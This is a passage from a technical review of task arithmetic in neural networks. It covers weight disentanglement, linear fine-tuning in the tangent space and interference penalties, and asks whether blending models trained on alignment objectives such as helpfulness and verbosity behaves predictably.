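The error is the sum of the average distances for the two tasks, each taken over that task's own inputs. The distance is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree, so the error is at most 2. If adding the second vector changes 5% of the predictions on the first task, and adding the first changes 8% of those on the second, the error is 0.13.

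They computed this error on a 20 × 20 grid of coefficients between −3 and 3, with 2,048 test images per dataset. In ViT-B/32, the error was very low in a small region around the base weights and rose when both coefficients were above 1. This is consistent with the best α for addition usually being below 1. The region of low error was larger in the linearized models and grew with the size of the encoder. T5-Base, a language model fine-tuned on film reviews and on science questions, also had a clear region of low error.

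The error doesn't measure whether the predictions are right. A model that misclassifies every image in the same way before and after the second vector is added has an error of zero. Changes in the logits that leave the top class the same don't count toward the error either, so it can be low even when the vectors interfere a good deal.

A more basic problem is that the error must be zero when both coefficients are zero, because nothing has been added. Low error near the base weights can simply mean that the task vectors have had little effect. Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024) give an example in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*. They studied image models that, unlike CLIP in its usual form, need a new classifier for each task. For each task, they trained the classifier with the encoder frozen, then fine-tuned the encoder with the classifier frozen.

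All the pretrained encoders, including those trained without any text, had low disentanglement error near the base weights. The table gives average accuracies over the same eight tasks for some of the ViT-B/16 encoders. The masked autoencoder learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and DINO also pretrains without labels.

| Pretraining | New classifiers only | Eight task vectors added | Best α | Separate fine-tuned models |
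|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 72.1 | 73.8 | 0.05 | 90.0 |
| Masked autoencoder | 62.8 | 63.1 | 0.05 | 84.5 |
| DINO | 82.2 | 82.2 | 0.00 | 90.6 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 86.0 | 89.6 | 0.15 | 92.6 |

For DINO, the best coefficient was zero, so the combined model scored 82.2%, or 91% of the accuracy of separate models, without using the task vectors. Hazimeh and colleagues conclude that most of the performance comes from the classifiers, and that for most schemes, adding task vectors contributes 2 to 3 points at the best coefficient. Task vectors clearly had an effect in the earlier CLIP experiments, where adding them raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 48.4% to 71.4% with no new classifiers.

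### Pretraining makes addition possible

To find out where disentanglement comes from, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with encoders whose starting weights were random.

| Encoder with random starting weights | Before training | Single-task average | All eight added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 5.3 | 48.5 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.8 | 40.6 | 4.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 5.2 | 18.0 | 4.8 |

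"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" concludes that disentanglement emerges during pretraining. A randomly initialized ViT-B/32 learned the tasks separately to an average accuracy of 48.5%, but adding its task vectors together produced a model that did no better than chance. The disentanglement error was high for every pair of tasks plotted.

The linearized version of the random ViT-B/32 behaved the same way, reaching 27.8% on single tasks and 3.8% after addition. A network that starts from random weights has much more to learn, so its weights may move further and meet more curvature. But curvature can't explain the linearized network's result, because that network has no curvature at any distance.

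This second result also shows that linearity is not sufficient for addition to work. The model's outputs are exactly linear in its weights, so the effects of the eight vectors add perfectly, but the combined model is still useless because each vector disturbs the other seven tasks. The CLIP results, where addition worked well in networks that were not linear, are strong evidence that linearity is not necessary either.

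The control doesn't show which aspect of pretraining matters. Hazimeh and colleagues found the lowest disentanglement error in CLIP, which was trained on far more data than the other encoders but also with a different objective. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, which restates the CLIP results, says that how disentanglement emerges is an unanswered question.

### Linearity inside the network

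Zhou and colleagues approach addition through the network's internal features. Their term for the feature linearity described in the first section is cross-task linearity: if θᵢ and θⱼ are fine-tuned on different tasks from the same base, then at every layer ℓ,

f^(ℓ)(αθᵢ + (1 − α)θⱼ) ≈ αf^(ℓ)(θᵢ) + (1 − α)f^(ℓ)(θⱼ)

They found this close match in direction and length in small networks trained on rotated digits and on different groups of CIFAR-100 image classes, in CLIP encoders on the eight tasks above, and in T5 on six language datasets. The two fine-tuned models' features were noticeably less similar to each other, so the match did not occur just because the two models were almost the same.

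They also tested whether blending features could replace blending weights. For ViT-B/32, they averaged the features of two edited models at the ninth block and fed the result into the remaining layers of the base model. This stitched model performed well on both tasks. With the features of only one edited model, it performed well only on that model's task. Subtraction worked similarly in ViT-L/14, where subtracting the feature change caused by a task vector sharply reduced accuracy on that task but barely changed accuracy on the pretraining task.

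This explains addition more mechanically than disentanglement does. The averaged features still contain the information each task needs, and the later layers can use it. But this explanation doesn't show why the later layers can use one task's information without interference from the other's.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for the cause. In a small image network, cross-task linearity became more accurate with more pretraining, and with fine-tuning data that was more like the pretraining data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. They also prove a bound on the interpolation gap, which is, apart from higher-order terms,

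gap ≤ ½α(1 − α) · λ_max · ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖²

where λ_max bounds the curvature at the base weights. Models should therefore blend linearly if they are close together, or if the network curves little, or both. For ResNet-20 image networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the product on the right explained 90% of the variation in the gap. Distance alone explained 84% and curvature alone 78%.

This check was narrower than the theory because it used the gap in loss rather than in features or logits, and both models in each pair were fine-tuned on the same dataset with different settings. It supports the general idea that curvature and distance matter together, but provides little evidence about the features of models trained on different tasks.

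### Why cross-task linearity and the CLIP test can both be right

Zhou and colleagues found near-linearity in much the same CLIP models for which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that post-hoc linearization lost a lot of performance. These results seem at first to conflict, because if the outputs were exactly linear along the line from the base model to a fine-tuned model, the slope at the base would predict the fine-tuned model's outputs exactly and linearization would lose nothing.

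Zhou and colleagues reply that their property is only approximate and doesn't assume that the first-order expansion is accurate. The small steps in their subtraction test support this. They compared the base model's features with the average of the features at α = 0.4 and α = −0.4. If the curvature h is constant, this comparison is off by ½ × 0.4² × h, or 0.08h, about a sixth of the tangent error at α = 1. Curvature that barely affects the subtraction test can therefore cause a substantial error in the tangent approximation. The test is also easier to pass because it measures the similarity of whole feature vectors, including the part that fine-tuning doesn't change.

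They also argue that weight disentanglement is roughly a consequence of cross-task linearity. Their theorem assumes that linearity between models i and j, and between j and k, implies linearity between i and k, which they conjecture but don't prove. For two task vectors it gives

f(θ0 + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ≈ ⅓f(θ0 + 3α₁τ₁) + ⅓f(θ0 + 3α₂τ₂) + ⅓f(θ0)

The right-hand side is a sum with one part for each task vector, as in the definition of disentanglement. But disentanglement also requires each vector's part to vanish on the other tasks' inputs, which the theorem doesn't guarantee and the random-weights experiment didn't find. The theorem also covers only small coefficients. If cross-task linearity holds for single task vectors up to a strength of 1, the theorem applies to a sum of eight only when each coefficient is at most 1/9.

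Zhou and colleagues leave a thorough study of large language models to future work. On this question, they mainly contribute evidence that models that fail the tangent test still have a weaker kind of linearity, at least for blends that stay close to the base weights.

### Does disentanglement explain addition or restate it?

Weight disentanglement is equivalent to the task-arithmetic property, so it is nearly circular to say that task vectors can be added because the network is disentangled. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection, arguing that disentanglement describes the desired outcome but not the features of the base model or the task vectors that produce it.

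The objection is largely correct, but the concept is still useful and describes well what needs explaining. It separates interference from both accuracy and linearity, and researchers used its measurable error to show that pretraining matters.

Weight disentanglement is also stricter than addition requires in practice. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* mentions that the task vector for handwritten digits can improve accuracy on house numbers. This couldn't happen in a perfectly disentangled model, because each vector would have no effect outside its own dataset. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call disentanglement the only necessary condition for task arithmetic, which is true under their exact definition, but people who merge models usually just want high accuracy on every task, and some kinds of interference improve it.

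One proposed explanation is that task vectors are nearly orthogonal. The same paper found that this was usually true of CLIP's task vectors, with larger overlaps between related tasks, and speculated that it limits interference. But orthogonal weight changes can still affect the same outputs. If a network returns a + b, a task vector that changes only a is orthogonal to one that changes only b, yet each changes the outputs on the other's task by its full amount. Disentanglement requires τ₂ to be orthogonal to the gradients of the first task's outputs, rather than to τ₁.

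Liu and colleagues propose task-feature specialization as a deeper cause. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature and suppose that different tasks rely on different columns. In the linearized model, this leads to disentanglement. Training on the second task changes only the columns that task uses, because the gradients for the others are zero. The first task's outputs don't depend on those columns, so J(x)τ₂ is zero on the first task's inputs.

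This explains why task vectors can be added, but it relies on strong assumptions. The proof uses the linearization that failed for ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tasks often share features, which breaks the guarantee. Their evidence that pretrained models specialize is indirect. They prove that specialization would make the columns for different tasks orthogonal, and they find that the angles between columns in a pretrained CLIP encoder cluster sharply around 90°. But random vectors with hundreds of entries also meet at angles within a few degrees of 90°, so an encoder with random weights would show a similar peak even though it can't do task arithmetic.

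They also turn the idea into a training method that adds a penalty during fine-tuning when the columns of the weight update are not orthogonal. The method consistently improved several ways of combining task vectors. This improvement is better evidence than the angles in the base model that the geometry of the update matters.

### Alignment objectives share their prompts

All the image results above come from datasets that hardly overlap. A photograph of a car never appears among the handwritten digits, so a network can in principle treat the two separately. Alignment objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, however, are all supposed to affect the answer to the same prompt.

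The definition of disentanglement can't apply to a prompt that belongs to both tasks. The output with both vectors would have to equal the output with τ₁ alone and also the output with τ₂ alone. This can hold for every choice of coefficients only if neither vector changes the output.

When two task vectors affect the same prompt, people want their effects to add. If a harmlessness vector raises the logit of a refusal by 3 and a helpfulness vector lowers it by 2, the combination should raise it by 1. In the second-order expansion, both slopes can be large, but the interaction τ₁ᵀHτ₂ has to be small. To predict the effect of scaling each vector, its own curvature term has to be small too. The tangent account has these same requirements, so blending alignment objectives predictably requires something close to linearity, even though merging image classifiers turned out not to.

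Testing the objectives one at a time can't confirm this. In the two-weight network f = a·b·x, suppose one vector adds 1 to a and the other adds 1 to b. At x = 1, the output is exactly linear in each vector's coefficient when the other coefficient is zero. When both vectors are added at full strength, the output is 4, while linearity predicts 3.

Disentanglement still matters when an alignment change should leave unrelated abilities intact. The clearest language example in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* uses GPT-2 Large, an early generative model. Subtracting a task vector for toxic comments cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is lower for a model that predicts text better, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure. The experiment shows that subtracting a task vector can weaken a behaviour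 with little damage to ordinary text prediction, but it used only one task vector, so it doesn't show how two objectives would combine.

In the most relevant experiments on overlapping data, Zhou and colleagues gradually replaced the images in one fine-tuning dataset with images from the other until the two were identical. Cross-task linearity stayed about as accurate throughout, so sharing inputs doesn't seem to harm linear blending by itself. But the two models were never trained to give different answers for the same image, which is the situation when a helpful reply and a harmless one conflict.

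## Does training in the tangent space make combined models more predictable?

When two alignment objectives share the same prompts, combining them predictably requires the model's outputs to change almost linearly with its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, but linear fine-tuning does, because it trains the linearized model. The effects of task vectors then add exactly, but the combined model can still perform badly, as happened with the linearized encoders that had random weights.

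### How linear fine-tuning works

The linearized model's output is f(x; θ0) + J(x)τ. Software can compute both terms together using a Jacobian-vector product, without building the Jacobian. At each operation, it computes the value at the base weights and the rate at which that value changes as the weights move along τ.

For the two-weight network f = a·b·x with a = b = 1, x = 1 and τ = (0.1, 0.1), the software starts with a value of 1 and a rate of 0.1 for each weight. By the product rule, a·b has the value 1 and the rate 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.2. Their sum, 1.2, is the linearized output, computed in a single pass through the network.

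The code that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues published keeps two copies of the weights. One copy stays frozen at θ0, training updates the other, and the difference between them is τ. In the CLIP experiments, they linearized only the image encoder, then rescaled its output to a fixed length before comparing it with the class descriptions. The rescaling doesn't affect which class scores highest, but it makes the final logits linear in α only up to a scale factor that differs between images.

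Using the trained model requires keeping both θ0 and τ and running the Jacobian-vector product on every input. Loading the weights θ0 + τ into the ordinary network gives a different function. Running the model with many task vectors takes no more compute than running it with one, because users can add the vectors together beforehand.

The linearized model runs two to three times slower and also takes more time and memory to train. Liu and colleagues, who proposed task-feature specialization, compared both kinds of fine-tuning on ViT-L/14. Linear fine-tuning took 281 minutes and a peak of 68 gigabytes of memory, compared with 158 minutes and 43 gigabytes for standard fine-tuning.

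### Results on image classification

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated their eight-task experiments with linearly fine-tuned task vectors, using the same training settings as for ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracies in percent. Lower is better for subtraction.

| Encoder | Addition, ordinary | Addition, linear | After subtraction, ordinary | After subtraction, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
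| ViT-B/32 | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5 | 81.3 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 85.1 | 88.5 | 18.0 | 7.9 |

Linear fine-tuning did better in every comparison. Its advantage in task addition was smallest for the largest encoder, at 3.4 points compared with 5.1 for ViT-B/32. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that larger models stay closer to the tangent regime even with ordinary fine-tuning, because each weight has to change less to fit the training data.

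Dividing absolute by normalized accuracy gives rough single-task averages of 90% for the linearly fine-tuned ViT-B/32, 93% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 70% for post-hoc linearization. Training in the linearized model therefore recovers most of the accuracy that post-hoc linearization loses. When all eight vectors are combined, the linearly fine-tuned model keeps about 68% of its single-task improvement, compared with 51% for ordinary fine-tuning and 41% for post-hoc linearization. This is better evidence of reduced interference than the post-hoc results.

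Training explains less of the improvement in subtraction. Post-hoc linearization, which runs an ordinary task vector in the linearized model, accounted for about 70% of the improvement for ViT-B/32, lowering target accuracy to 14.8%. For ViT-B/16, it lowered target accuracy to 10.8%, slightly better than linear fine-tuning.

The advantage of linear fine-tuning in addition also depends on the pretrained model. With a convolutional CLIP encoder, linear fine-tuning raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.1%. With a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet labels, however, addition reached 54.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and only 41.8% after linear fine-tuning. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the loss to weaker single-task performance and note that linear fine-tuning had the higher normalized accuracy, 66.1% compared with 52.2%. But normalized accuracy can't be lower than absolute accuracy, so either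 the 52.2% or the 54.9% must be wrong.

Linear fine-tuning improves predictability most clearly when nobody tunes α. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, added all eight task vectors to ViT-B/32 at full strength. After ordinary fine-tuning, the combined model's accuracy was 32.0%, well below the base model's 48.4%. After linear fine-tuning, it was 76.7%, close to the 78.8% at the best α. With a linearized model, computing J(x)τ once per task vector for a given input also lets one calculate the output in advance for every choice of coefficients.

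### Why an exactly linear model still has interference

Suppose someone trains the linearized model on a single example, x₁. Gradient descent can only produce a task vector of the form τ = cJ(x₁)ᵀ, which changes the output at x₁ by cK(x₁, x₁) and the output at any other input x₂ by cK(x₂, x₁). Therefore

change at x₂ = [K(x₂, x₁) / K(x₁, x₁)] × change at x₁

Let the gradients at x₁ and x₂ be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Then K(x₁, x₁) is 1 and K(x₂, x₁) is 0.6. Training that raises the output at x₁ by 1 gives the task vector (1, 0), which also raises the output at x₂ by 0.6.

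Suppose someone else separately trains the model to raise the output at x₂ by 1. Their task vector is (0.6, 0.8), and it also raises the output at x₁ by 0.6. Adding the two vectors raises both outputs by 1.6 instead of 1, which an α of 0.625 would correct. If the second task had required lowering the output at x₂ by 1, the combination would change the outputs by only 0.4 and −0.4, and the right α would be 2.5. When some of the combined tasks reinforce each other and others cancel, a single coefficient generally can't correct all of them.

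With many training examples, the second task vector changes the output on a first-task input x by

J(x)τ₂ = Σₖ cₖK(x, xₖ)

where the sum runs over the second task's examples. The interference vanishes if the kernel is zero between the two tasks' inputs, or if the terms happen to cancel. Ordinary fine-tuning can interfere through first-order effects like these as well as through curvature, so linearization removes only one of the two sources.

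### Eigenfunctions confined to one task

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for a property of the kernel that would prevent interference. Any such kernel can be written as

K(x, x′) = Σ λᵨφᵨ(x)φᵨ(x′)

The functions φᵨ are the kernel's eigenfunctions. Kernel regression learns combinations of these functions, and the eigenvalues λᵨ measure how strongly each one contributes. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proved that tasks don't interfere if each task uses only eigenfunctions that are zero outside its own inputs, because what the model learns for one task then doesn't change its outputs on the other tasks' inputs.

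The kernel in the two-input example does not meet this condition, because both of its eigenfunctions are nonzero at both inputs. Up to scaling, they take the values (1, 1) and (1, −1) at x₁ and x₂, with eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for confined eigenfunctions in CLIP using 200 images from a training dataset and 200 from a control dataset. They computed the kernel between the training images and all the images, decomposed it, and added up the squared eigenfunctions at each image. With satellite images for training and cars as the control, the totals were much higher on the satellite images. Other pairs of datasets gave similar results. The eigenfunctions of an encoder with random weights were much less confined, which is consistent with that encoder's failure at task addition.

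This evidence is suggestive, but the measure is crude because it counts every eigenfunction equally, regardless of how much the trained model relies on it. Some of the difference may also arise because the calculation compares training images with themselves but never compares control images with each other.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues add that confined eigenfunctions are not always necessary, because spread-out ones can cancel outside a task's inputs. In the two-input example, half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1) is (1, 0), which changes the output at x₁ alone. The task vector (1, −0.75) produces this change, since its effect at x₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Training on x₁ alone does not reach that vector, because it stops at the task vector (1, 0).

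If the eigenfunctions are linearly independent on each task's inputs, they can't cancel there, so confinement becomes necessary. For example, if the data lie evenly around a ring, the eigenfunctions of an untrained fully connected network are sine waves. Different sine waves can't cancel along a whole arc, so this network can't do task arithmetic on tasks that occupy separate arcs.

### Penalizing interference during training

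Porrello and colleagues try to find vectors like (1, −0.75) by changing the training loss. While training one task vector, they penalize the average squared length of J(x)τ on the other tasks' inputs, a quantity known as representation drift. Here J(x) is the Jacobian of the network's final-layer features. The penalty is proportional to

τᵀGτ, where G is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the other tasks' inputs

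This penalty resembles ½τᵀFτ, the approximation for a KL penalty, but it limits changes to the model's outputs on inputs from other tasks, whereas a KL penalty limits them on the training prompts.

In the two-input example, adding the penalty for x₂ to the squared loss at x₁ moves the first task vector from (1, 0) to (1, −0.75). The second task vector, trained with a penalty for x₁, becomes (0, 1.25). Their sum is (1, 0.5), which raises both outputs by exactly 1 without tuning α.

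In a real network, G has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 100 million weights it would have 10¹⁶ entries. Porrello and colleagues use an established approximation called KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). KFAC treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of G with two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, this reduces about 348 billion entries to 1.2 million. Estimating the matrices for all eight image tasks took four minutes.

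The penalty raised the combined accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 78.8% to 86.0%, and of ViT-L/14 from 88.0% to 91.6%. Average single-task accuracy for ViT-B/32 stayed at about 88%, so the gain came from reducing interference without weakening the task vectors. At α = 1, the combined model still scored 85.8%. After the target task's vector was subtracted, ViT-B/32 kept only 3.4% accuracy on that task, compared with 9.3% for linear fine-tuning without the penalty.

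Porrello and colleagues also tested the method on T5-base, a language model with about 220 million weights, using six datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. The combined model scored 78.7%, compared with 76.9% for plain linear fine-tuning and 75.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. An older penalty, τJp, which measures drift on the other tasks' actual data, reached 81.3%. A single model trained on all six datasets scored 83.6%. The approximation to G therefore seems to hurt performance on language tasks, although the two penalties performed about equally well on images.

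### Restricting an ordinary update

Other researchers keep the ordinary network and restrict how fine-tuning can change it. In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) train only the four weight matrices in each attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between words or image patches. Post-hoc linearization lowered accuracy less in these models than in fully fine-tuned ones, so Jin and colleagues argue that attention layers stay closer to the tangent regime. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because attention scores depend on the product of two weight matrices, much as the two-weight network's output depends on a·b.

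Adding the eight task vectors to ViT-B/32 gave 78.4% accuracy with attention-only tuning, 76.3% with linear fine-tuning and 70.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues also combined seven language tasks in Flan-T5-base, an instruction-tuned version of T5. The seven scores average 85.3 for attention-only tuning, 77.8 for linear fine-tuning and 73.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. In their comparison of training times, attention-only tuning took 10 minutes to train a model with 222 million weights, compared with 18 minutes for ordinary and 41 for linear fine-tuning.

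A control experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the explanation. When the attention layers were trained together with the feed-forward layers, the transformer's other main component, including the biases of both, the combined model's accuracy was still 77.8%. Most of the 8-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to come from freezing the few remaining parameters, and restricting training to attention seems to add little.

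Liu and colleagues' penalty on non-orthogonal updates also restricts ordinary fine-tuning. For each weight matrix with update ΔW, it equals

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

which is smallest when the columns of the update are at right angles and have length one. In ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the combined accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 70.3% to 73.4% and of ViT-L/14 from 84.1% to 88.2%. On ViT-L/14 it added only 19 minutes to the 158 that ordinary fine-tuning took.

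Normalized accuracy rose far more, from 77.6% to 93.9% for ViT-B/32 and to 100.1% for ViT-L/14. Liu and colleagues interpret values near 100% as a sign of almost no interference. But dividing the absolute accuracies by the normalized ones suggests that the penalty lowered average single-task accuracy from about 91% to 78% for ViT-B/32, and from 94% to 88% for ViT-L/14. Much of the rise in normalized accuracy therefore comes from weaker single-task models.

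The method's proof also relies on the first-order expansion, which needs small updates. Liu and colleagues emphasize that the penalty limits long columns, but it also pushes short columns to grow towards length one, which could take the network further from its base weights. They tested the method only on CLIP's image encoders, so whether it helps language models is unknown.

### Copying linear behaviour into an ordinary network

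Linearized models are slow to run and can't fit individual tasks as well as the full network can. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, ICML 2026) addresses both problems by training a linearized teacher alongside an ordinary network, the student. The student learns the task while also matching the teacher's final-layer features.

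Each training step multiplies the teacher's and student's task vectors by the same random α between 0.5 and 1, then compares the resulting features. The teacher's features change in exact proportion to α, so the student learns to respond in nearly the same way. The teacher is discarded after training, and on ViT-L/14 the student runs 3.2 times as fast as a linearized model. However, each training step on ViT-B/32 takes about four times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning and needs twice the memory.

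Both models also have a drift penalty. Porrello and colleagues' version needs matrices from every other task, so adding a new task requires retraining the old task vectors. Sommariva and colleagues instead compute the matrices once from general data, using a sample from a large image collection for CLIP and 100,000 web texts for T5.

The comparison covers eight image tasks and the six language datasets that Porrello and colleagues used. The table gives the combined model's accuracy in percent, both with every task vector at full strength and with the best α. The base models score 48.4% on the image tasks and 61.7% on the language datasets.

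| Fine-tuning method | ViT-B/32, α = 1 | ViT-B/32, best α | T5-base, α = 1 | T5-base, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0 | 73.5 | 42.0 | 78.2 |
| Attention only | 22.5 | 78.2 | 51.6 | 76.7 |
| Linear | 77.4 | 78.9 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| Linear, KFAC penalty | 86.0 | 86.1 | 79.1 | 79.5 |
| Linear, τJp penalty | 85.0 | 85.6 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Distilled | 88.3 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 82.4 |

Linear fine-tuning makes the choice of α matter much less on both images and language. Its effect on the best accuracy is less certain for language. Ordinary fine-tuning beats linear fine-tuning on T5-base by 1.8 points here, but Porrello and colleagues found linear fine-tuning ahead by 1.2. Attention-only tuning trails ordinary fine-tuning on T5-base in both papers, but not in Jin and colleagues' experiments on Flan-T5. Attention-only tuning also does worse than ordinary fine-tuning at full strength on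 ViT-B/32, so a model that stays close to linear with one task vector won't necessarily stay accurate with the sum of eight.

The distilled student beats its teacher after merging, and on T5 it is also better at each individual task. Sommariva and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary network's greater flexibility. But when a task vector is subtracted to remove a task, the student does much worse than the penalized linear models. On ViT-B/32, it retains 9.6% accuracy on the target task, compared with 2.8% for linear fine-tuning with the KFAC penalty. This is possibly because training compares student and teacher only at positive values of α, so the student is not directly trained to behave linearly under subtraction.

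To check how linear the student is, Sommariva and colleagues averaged the features of eight fine-tuned models and compared them with the features of a single model with their averaged weights. The difference was close to zero, and far smaller than for ordinary fine-tuning. But this interpolation gap is a lenient test of linearity. If only one of the eight task vectors affects a given input and the curvature h is constant, the size of the gap is 7h/128, about a ninth of the tangent error at α = 1.

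They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Distillation was mainly responsible for the student's linearity, while the drift penalty was mainly responsible for limiting each task vector's effects to its own inputs. Either one alone improved the merged model, but the penalty alone came closer to the full method's accuracy. This supports the view that merging classifiers well depends more on avoiding interference than on the models being linear.

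That ranking may not hold for alignment objectives, because they share prompts. A drift penalty computed on one objective's prompts would penalize some of the changes meant to serve another objective. In a preliminary test of preference training on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Sommariva and colleagues used distillation without the penalty.

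## Do models trained on different preferences blend smoothly?

Usually they do, at least when the blend lies between the original models. Researchers have blended the weights of preference-trained models since 2023, and the blended models usually write sensible text and trade one preference off against another. But most of these studies aimed to produce useful models. They report rewards and benchmark scores, which depend on the logits in complicated ways, and they mostly compare blends with retrained models or other training methods rather than with a linear prediction. Some of the published results are detailed enough for readers to compare them with a linear prediction afterwards.

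### Blending two rewards

Rame and colleagues tested rewarded soups on LLaMA-7B, a language model already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it twice using reinforcement learning with LoRA, with a different reward model each time. For news summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. They then blended the two models' weights at coefficients from 0 to 1 and plotted one reward against the other. Other tasks included summarizing Reddit posts, answering Stack Exchange questions and writing film reviews.

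The curve of blended models lay above the straight line joining the two trained models, so at a given level of one reward, blending kept more of the other than a linear trade-off would. The usual method is to retrain the model for each weighting of the two rewards, which takes much more training. Rame and colleagues compared blending with retraining by the area between each curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for blending and 0.340 for retraining. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for blending and 1.186 for retraining.

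The tangent explanation predicts roughly this result, because blending two optimal models trained with the same KL penalty approximates retraining on the weighted reward in the tangent regime. But Rame and colleagues' theory predicts the same result without assuming anything about logits, only that each reward is a quadratic function of the weights and that all the rewards curve along the same axes. They consider this reasonable when the weights stay close together.

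A model with a single weight θ illustrates the theory. Let the rewards be R₁ = −(θ − 1)² and R₂ = −(θ + 1)². Training for R₁ gives θ = 1 and training for R₂ gives θ = −1, and each model scores 0 on its own reward and −4 on the other. The equal blend, θ = 0, scores −1 on both rewards, while averaging the two models' scores would give −2. Moving 10% of the way from θ = 1 to θ = −1 lowers R₁ by only 0.04, because a reward is nearly flat close to its maximum, and raises R₂ by 0.76.

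In this theory, the trade-off curve bows upward because the rewards are curved. Curvature also affects which blend is best. If R₂ is four times as curved as R₁, the best model for the sum of the rewards is θ = −0.6, which is 80% of the way from the R₁ model to the R₂ model. With many weights, the ideal share can differ between weights, in which case no single blend is optimal.

Trade-off curves are a poor test of the tangent explanation because they leave out α. If the blend at α = 0.5 behaved as a linear model would at α = 0.9, the blended models could still trace the same curve. Rame and colleagues did look at the coefficients for image captioning, and found that a user's weighting of the two rewards also worked as the mixing coefficient. This is closer to a test of predictability, but it still concerns rewards instead of logits.

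### Recovering lost abilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can weaken a model's existing abilities, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues measured this loss on OpenLLaMA-3B in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023). They first trained the model on chat conversations, then trained it to be helpful and harmless by repeatedly sampling several answers to each prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while performance on common-sense questions improved at first and then declined.

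They then averaged the weights from before and after this alignment training, which recovered some of the lost abilities but lowered the reward. The other remedies, which included stopping training early, using LoRA, and penalizing changes to the outputs or the weights, had the same drawback, and averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them. The penalty on squared weight distance also keeps the model near its starting point, but averaging did better, so its benefit seems to depend on more than staying close to that point.

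Lin and colleagues explain the benefit by feature diversity, using a simplified classifier f(x) = wΦ(x), where Φ selects features of the input and w turns them into an answer. Averaging two such models, a and b, gives

¼(w_aΦ_a + w_bΦ_b + w_aΦ_b + w_bΦ_a)

whereas averaging their outputs would give ½(w_aΦ_a + w_bΦ_b). The two extra terms apply one model's answer weights to the other model's features. Like the two-weight network f = a·b·x, this classifier is a product of two things that both change, so its output is curved along the line between the models. The theory therefore accounts for the benefit of averaging without the linearity that the tangent explanation requires.

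The best amount of averaging also varied between layers. Averaging only the lower layers improved both reward and performance on language tasks, which fits the idea that both rely on similar low-level features. Lin and colleagues therefore divided the model into several blocks, each with its own mixing coefficient, and consistently got a better trade-off than with a single coefficient. In a linearized model, the logit changes from each block's update would add up exactly. Checking whether they do would test linearity, but it requires measuring logits, and the trade-off curves show only reward and task performance.

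### Preference training in the tangent space

In *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Erdogan (2026) fine-tuned a linearized model with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Erdogan used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, and trained one task vector for helpfulness and another for verbosity, each on 6,000 preference pairs. An ordinary version of DPO provided two more task vectors for comparison. The combined models have the weights

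θ0 + α_h τ_h + α_v τ_v

where τ_h is the helpfulness vector and τ_v the verbosity vector. One sweep moved from pure verbosity to pure helpfulness, with the two coefficients adding up to 1. Another kept α_h at 1 and raised α_v from 0 to 1. The last also kept α_h at 1 but raised α_v to 5 in steps of 0.5.

Each model was scored on pairwise accuracy and on reward. Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher average log-probability than the other answer. For the reward scores, each model answered 100 prompts, and a separate reward model rated the answers for helpfulness and verbosity, with lower verbosity counting as better.

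The meaning of the results depends on whether Erdogan ran the combined vectors in the linearized model or loaded the combined weights into the ordinary network. In the linearized model, the logits are linear in both coefficients by construction, so smooth behaviour is little evidence about ordinary networks. Smooth behaviour in the ordinary network would be more surprising. The paper does not state which was used, but the details suggest the linearized model. The published algorithm computes a Jacobian-vector product on every forward pass. Erdogan also lists as limitations that generation could not reuse earlier computations and that the software did not fully support decoding methods other than greedy decoding. Standard software already provides both features for ordinary networks, so these limitations would not be expected with one.

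The table gives reward scores from the longest sweep, with α_h fixed at 1.

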